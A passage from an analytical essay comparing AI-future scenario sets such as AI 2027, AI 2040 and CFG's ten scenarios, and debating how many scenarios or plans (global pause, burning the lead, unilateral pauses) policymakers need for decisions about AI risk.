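This fork depends on whether the training run works, which nobody can decide by vote. An official therefore can't choose an ending, as in AI 2027, and has to find measures that help in both, such as protecting small companies against hacking. The technical success also leads to the worse ending, so readers can't assume that progress is good and failure is bad.

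CFG decided not to give the likelihood of each scenario because it wanted policymakers to take each one seriously and look at the decisions leading to it. The online essay *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* gives another reason for caution. Forecasters normally start from how often similar events have happened, but there is no obvious set of similar events for a transition to very advanced AI. In a 2019 tournament on AI progress run by the forecasting site Metaculus, the forecasts only narrowly beat chance. That is fairly weak evidence about forecasters in 2026, who have had seven more years of rapid progress to learn from.

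CFG made some judgements of likelihood when it discarded combinations it found implausible, but it didn't say how likely the remaining ones were. This leaves readers to supply their own odds, a problem Schneider warned about with the climate scenarios. Even a rough label such as "unlikely but serious" would help, without implying that anyone knows the precise odds.

### Two futures without a good and a bad one

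A pair of scenarios need not consist of a success and a disaster. The Foresight Institute, an American nonprofit that supports work on emerging technologies, published AI Pathways in 2025. It describes two possible worlds in 2035. In one, people develop powerful AI tools for particular purposes and avoid building autonomous general AI. The other follows "d/acc", Buterin's idea of speeding up defensive and decentralised technologies, and spreads capabilities more widely.

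Both scenarios are broadly hopeful, and each has drawbacks. A reader who prefers one has to explain why its drawbacks are worth accepting, rather than just choose survival over extinction. But readers can't learn from such a pair how either approach might end in disaster, and they learn less about what to do if companies build autonomous general AI anyway.

*Two AI Futures to Choose From* (Naam, 2026) contrasts two visions of a safe world. In the "Singleton" world, the most trustworthy developers build one extremely powerful AI. In the "Plural" world, almost everyone has access to many competing AIs. Naam separates the futures by who holds power rather than how fast AI develops, which draws attention to something the race and slowdown endings share. But he argues that history favours only the Plural world, so readers still have one future to choose and one to avoid.

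### How many scenarios planners recommend

Scenario planners have long warned about sets of only two or three scenarios. A 2013 review by Muhammad Amer, Tugrul Daim and Antonie Jetter summarised advice that two scenarios usually become an optimistic and a pessimistic extreme, and that with three, people may concentrate on the middle one. Peter Schwartz, a former head of scenario planning at Shell, warned in *The Art of the Long View* (1991) that people who see three scenarios tend to identify one as the most likely and then treat it as a forecast.

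Wack, who also worked at Shell, nevertheless recommended three scenarios in a 1985 article. One would describe the future that managers already expected and explain why it was fragile. The other two would explore the most important uncertainties. This reduces the problem with a middle scenario because the three don't lie on a line from bad to good.

Experiments support these warnings only indirectly. In a 1992 study, Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two Minolta cameras, one costing about $170 and the other about $240, and half chose each. Adding a third camera, at about $470, made the $240 one look like a compromise, and 57 percent chose it, while 22 percent chose the cheapest and 21 percent the most expensive.

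Choosing a camera is different from judging which future is likely, so the camera result doesn't prove that readers will take the middle of three scenarios as a forecast. It may be better evidence of how they choose between policies. Alexander describes Plan A as a "golden mean" between developing AI too fast and too slowly. Plan A looks moderate partly because AI 2040 also includes a shutdown. If the only alternatives were racing and burning the lead, Plan A's ten-year delay would be the extreme option.

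Another experiment suggests that using several scenarios can improve planning even if it doesn't improve forecasts. In a 2015 study by Shardul Phadnis and colleagues, transport experts judged long-term investments before and after using scenarios. After they used a single scenario, their opinion of an investment depended on how well it did in that scenario. After using several, they tended to prefer more flexible options. None of these studies establishes a best number of scenarios.

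### Why Alexander went back to two plans

In October 2026, Alexander, who had helped write both AI 2027 and AI 2040, reduced the longer list to two plans in *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026). He grouped Plan A, Plan S and "Other" under a global pause, which he calls Plan A, and Plans B, C+, C and "sort of D" under what he calls Plan C. In his Plan C, the leading companies that take alignment seriously agree to pause for as long as their joint lead lasts, spend that time on alignment research, and release a superintelligence just before their less careful competitors catch up.

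Alexander argues against SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". As he describes it, its supporters think a company worried about AI should stop whether or not others do, its concerned employees should resign, and a concerned country should restrict AI on its own. Alexander supports a global pause but fears that SURA would remove the most careful companies from the front of the race and leave no fallback if the race continued.

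Two groups make sense for this argument because Alexander is deciding where people should put their effort. A global pause needs public awareness, informed politicians and technology to verify a treaty. Burning the lead needs careful companies with a large lead, good alignment researchers and a willingness to stop in time. Someone with money or a career to commit has to choose before knowing which plan will happen. If the same work helps every plan in a group, that person doesn't need to know which of those plans will happen.

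The grouping is harder to defend when plans in the same group need different things. Suppose a donor can fund verification technology or an alignment team at a leading company. Verification adds 10 percentage points to the chance of survival if there is a global pause, which has a 10 percent chance. The alignment team adds 4 points if the company burns its lead, and nothing if it races, because nobody waits for the results. These figures are invented. If the donor gives the combined Plan C a 50 percent chance and assumes that the company will burn its lead, the choice looks like this:

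- Verification: 0.10 × 10 = 1 point
- Alignment team: 0.50 × 4 = 2 points

But if burning the lead has only a 15 percent chance and racing has the remaining 35 percent, the alignment team is worth 0.15 × 4 = 0.6 points, and the donor should fund verification instead. The alignment team would again be the better choice if its work also added more than about 1.1 points in a race, so the donor needs to know how useful alignment research is to a company that won't slow down.

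The distinction between burning the lead and racing matters in practice because AI 2040 gives the race better odds. The AI Futures Project also says on AI 2040's front page that it doesn't expect the winner to slow down unilaterally. Alexander recognises this difficulty and lists a separate goal of making sure that careful companies burn their lead. Pursuing that goal means trying to turn a race into Plan C, but his grouping already puts most of Plan D inside Plan C.

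Vitalik Buterin makes a broader version of this criticism in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He compares Alexander's Plan C with an openly aggressive call for American dominance in AI and finds them "basically the exact same thing" in practice. In both, people who consider themselves the good guys build dangerous AI quickly so that others don't get there first. This comparison ignores a real difference in what the careful companies intend to do with their lead. But until they stop, outsiders have little way to check their intentions, and competitors may respond to both plans by going faster.

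*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes a reply to Buterin in which Alexander says his first choice is a pause that includes governments and his second is a pause among the companies most concerned about alignment. He accepts that the companies might not agree on one. His view therefore includes at least three possibilities: a global pause, a pause among companies and a failure to pause. The last two need different preparations, but his two-plan summary doesn't separate them.

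### Options that cross the boundary

A company could also pause on its own without committing to stay paused. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) proposes that a leading company stop work on making AI more capable, move the staff who were doing it to alignment or products, and invite others to join. If its competitors didn't pause, it would resume training. This could lead to a wider pause, or the company could return to the race having lost some time.

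Irving doesn't think the proposal would be easy to carry out. A company would have to decide whether its competitors had really responded, using the kind of ambiguous evidence companies don't usually act on. OpenAI's short pauses in 2026, which Anthropic didn't follow, show how quickly that question might arise. Still, the proposal is an alternative to stopping permanently or continuing until the last moment, and a list that sorts plans only by whether a global pause happens would omit it.

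Other work can help both of Alexander's groups. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, agrees that preparing for a world without a global pause matters, and considers this Alexander's strongest point. But he doubts that work on one plan usually harms the other. For example, public awareness might also make a company more willing to use up its lead. He accepts that extreme unilateral stops could damage Plan C, but tentatively expects reasonable ones to help it on balance.

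People can simplify a choice like this without hiding what they have left out. In *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?*, Herd and cousin_it (2026) mention that there are other options, then compare only the two in their title. They exchanged statements privately and revised them until their positions were much closer. Narrowing the question let them find out where they disagreed. Asking how to split focus also suits their subject better than a choice between two endings would, because people can divide their effort in any proportion.

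The online post *Plan 1 and Plan 2* also states its limits. It asks whether readers would support an international stop to the race, called Plan 1, but notes that this plan is underspecified because it could come with or without a safety project that eventually allows AI research to resume. It says a simple support-or-oppose answer isn't for readers who think some versions would be good and others worse than nothing. A similar note on Alexander's groups could identify the conclusions that depend on treating the plans within each group as equivalent.

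### Coverage and detail

Some sets cover far more outcomes than AI 2040 or CFG. *Possible Futures* (Borretti, 2026) maps ten endings using six questions. The questions are whether people build superintelligence, whether they solve alignment, and, depending on the answers, who or what the AIs obey, how many superintelligences there are, whether people survive misaligned ones, and whether lesser AIs take nearly all jobs. Two more endings branch off at the start: a catastrophe caused by people misusing AI, and a "Butlerian Jihad", named after the revolt against thinking machines in the novel *Dune*.

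The map makes it easy to find a missing future. The race ending of AI 2027 is only one of its ten futures, "Classic Doom". But none of the six questions is about whether a company or country slows down, so the map shows where the world might end up but not which decisions would take it there.

The map's branching can also mislead a reader looking for odds. Splitting the chances equally at each fork would give misuse a one in three chance and Classic Doom one in 24, while splitting them equally among the endings would give each one in ten. Neither calculation uses any evidence about AI, and both show how partition dependence could affect a reader.

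Globaia's *How It Could Go* goes further, with 26 ways for people and AI to coexist, each charted by how much control people keep and how well off they are. It notes that most of these scenarios involve giving up control. This doesn't show that such futures are more likely, because splitting the futures in which people keep control into more types could reverse the majority.

| Set | Endings or plans | What separates them | Odds | What the reader loses |
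|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 | 2 | One committee's vote | None for the endings | Many other policies and outcomes |
| AI 2040 | 5 | One American decision | For plans and their results | A separate choice by China, and slow AI progress |
| CFG | 10 | Speed and concentration of development, then later events | Deliberately none | Much of the step-by-step detail |
| AI Pathways | 2 | The kind of AI people develop | None for either future | A clear picture of failure |
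| Borretti | 10 | Questions about what happens | None on the map | Most of the decisions behind an outcome |
| Globaia | 26 | Human control and wellbeing | For catastrophe in general | The route to each outcome |

More endings usually mean less detail in each, because writers and readers have limited time. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that AI 2027 is about 50 pages long, with a page or two for each period. If half of those pages were shared, two endings would have about 12 pages each. Ten endings would have two and a half pages each, enough for one or two periods at AI 2027's pace. Each yes-or-no fork doubles the number of endings, so a story with forks for the committee's vote, China's response, the difficulty of alignment and the speed of takeoff would have 16.

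Losing that detail matters because detail can expose a bad plan. In a short description of a treaty, a writer can state that inspectors enforce it, but in a longer story the writer has to work out which chips they find, what happens to the rest and who notices a secret project. However, a detailed story tests the plan under only one set of conditions.

Larsen proposes many competing scenarios, some predicting what will happen and others showing how a plan might work. Different people could then write them in depth. But if each author chose different assumptions about China, alignment and the speed of progress, readers couldn't tell whether a plan did better because of its merits or because its author had assumed easier conditions.

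Writing one detailed story and then changing one assumption at a time would take less work. Larsen suggests versions of Plan A with a single important difference, such as a limit on computing power. Each version could take a few pages, ending where the consequences stopped mattering or required a completely new story. AI 2027 could do the same for a ten-year takeoff or a DeepCent that overtakes OpenBrain, without narrating either through to 2030.

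Two full branches are enough when a third wouldn't change what the reader should do. Suppose a company is deciding whether to keep frozen copies of its models so that researchers can question them later. If the copies would be useful whether the company raced or slowed down, and a treaty or a war wouldn't change that, the company doesn't need ten endings. Two branches can also show that a particular decision could matter, or let a team rehearse a yes-or-no choice that it will have to make by a deadline.

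Two-ending scenarios aren't enough for a government dividing a budget between treaty inspectors, defences against hacking and alignment research. The value of each depends on how likely different futures are, and two branches may leave some of those futures out. A government would do better to start with a broad list and rough odds, then commission detailed stories for the few cases in which another million dollars could change the result.
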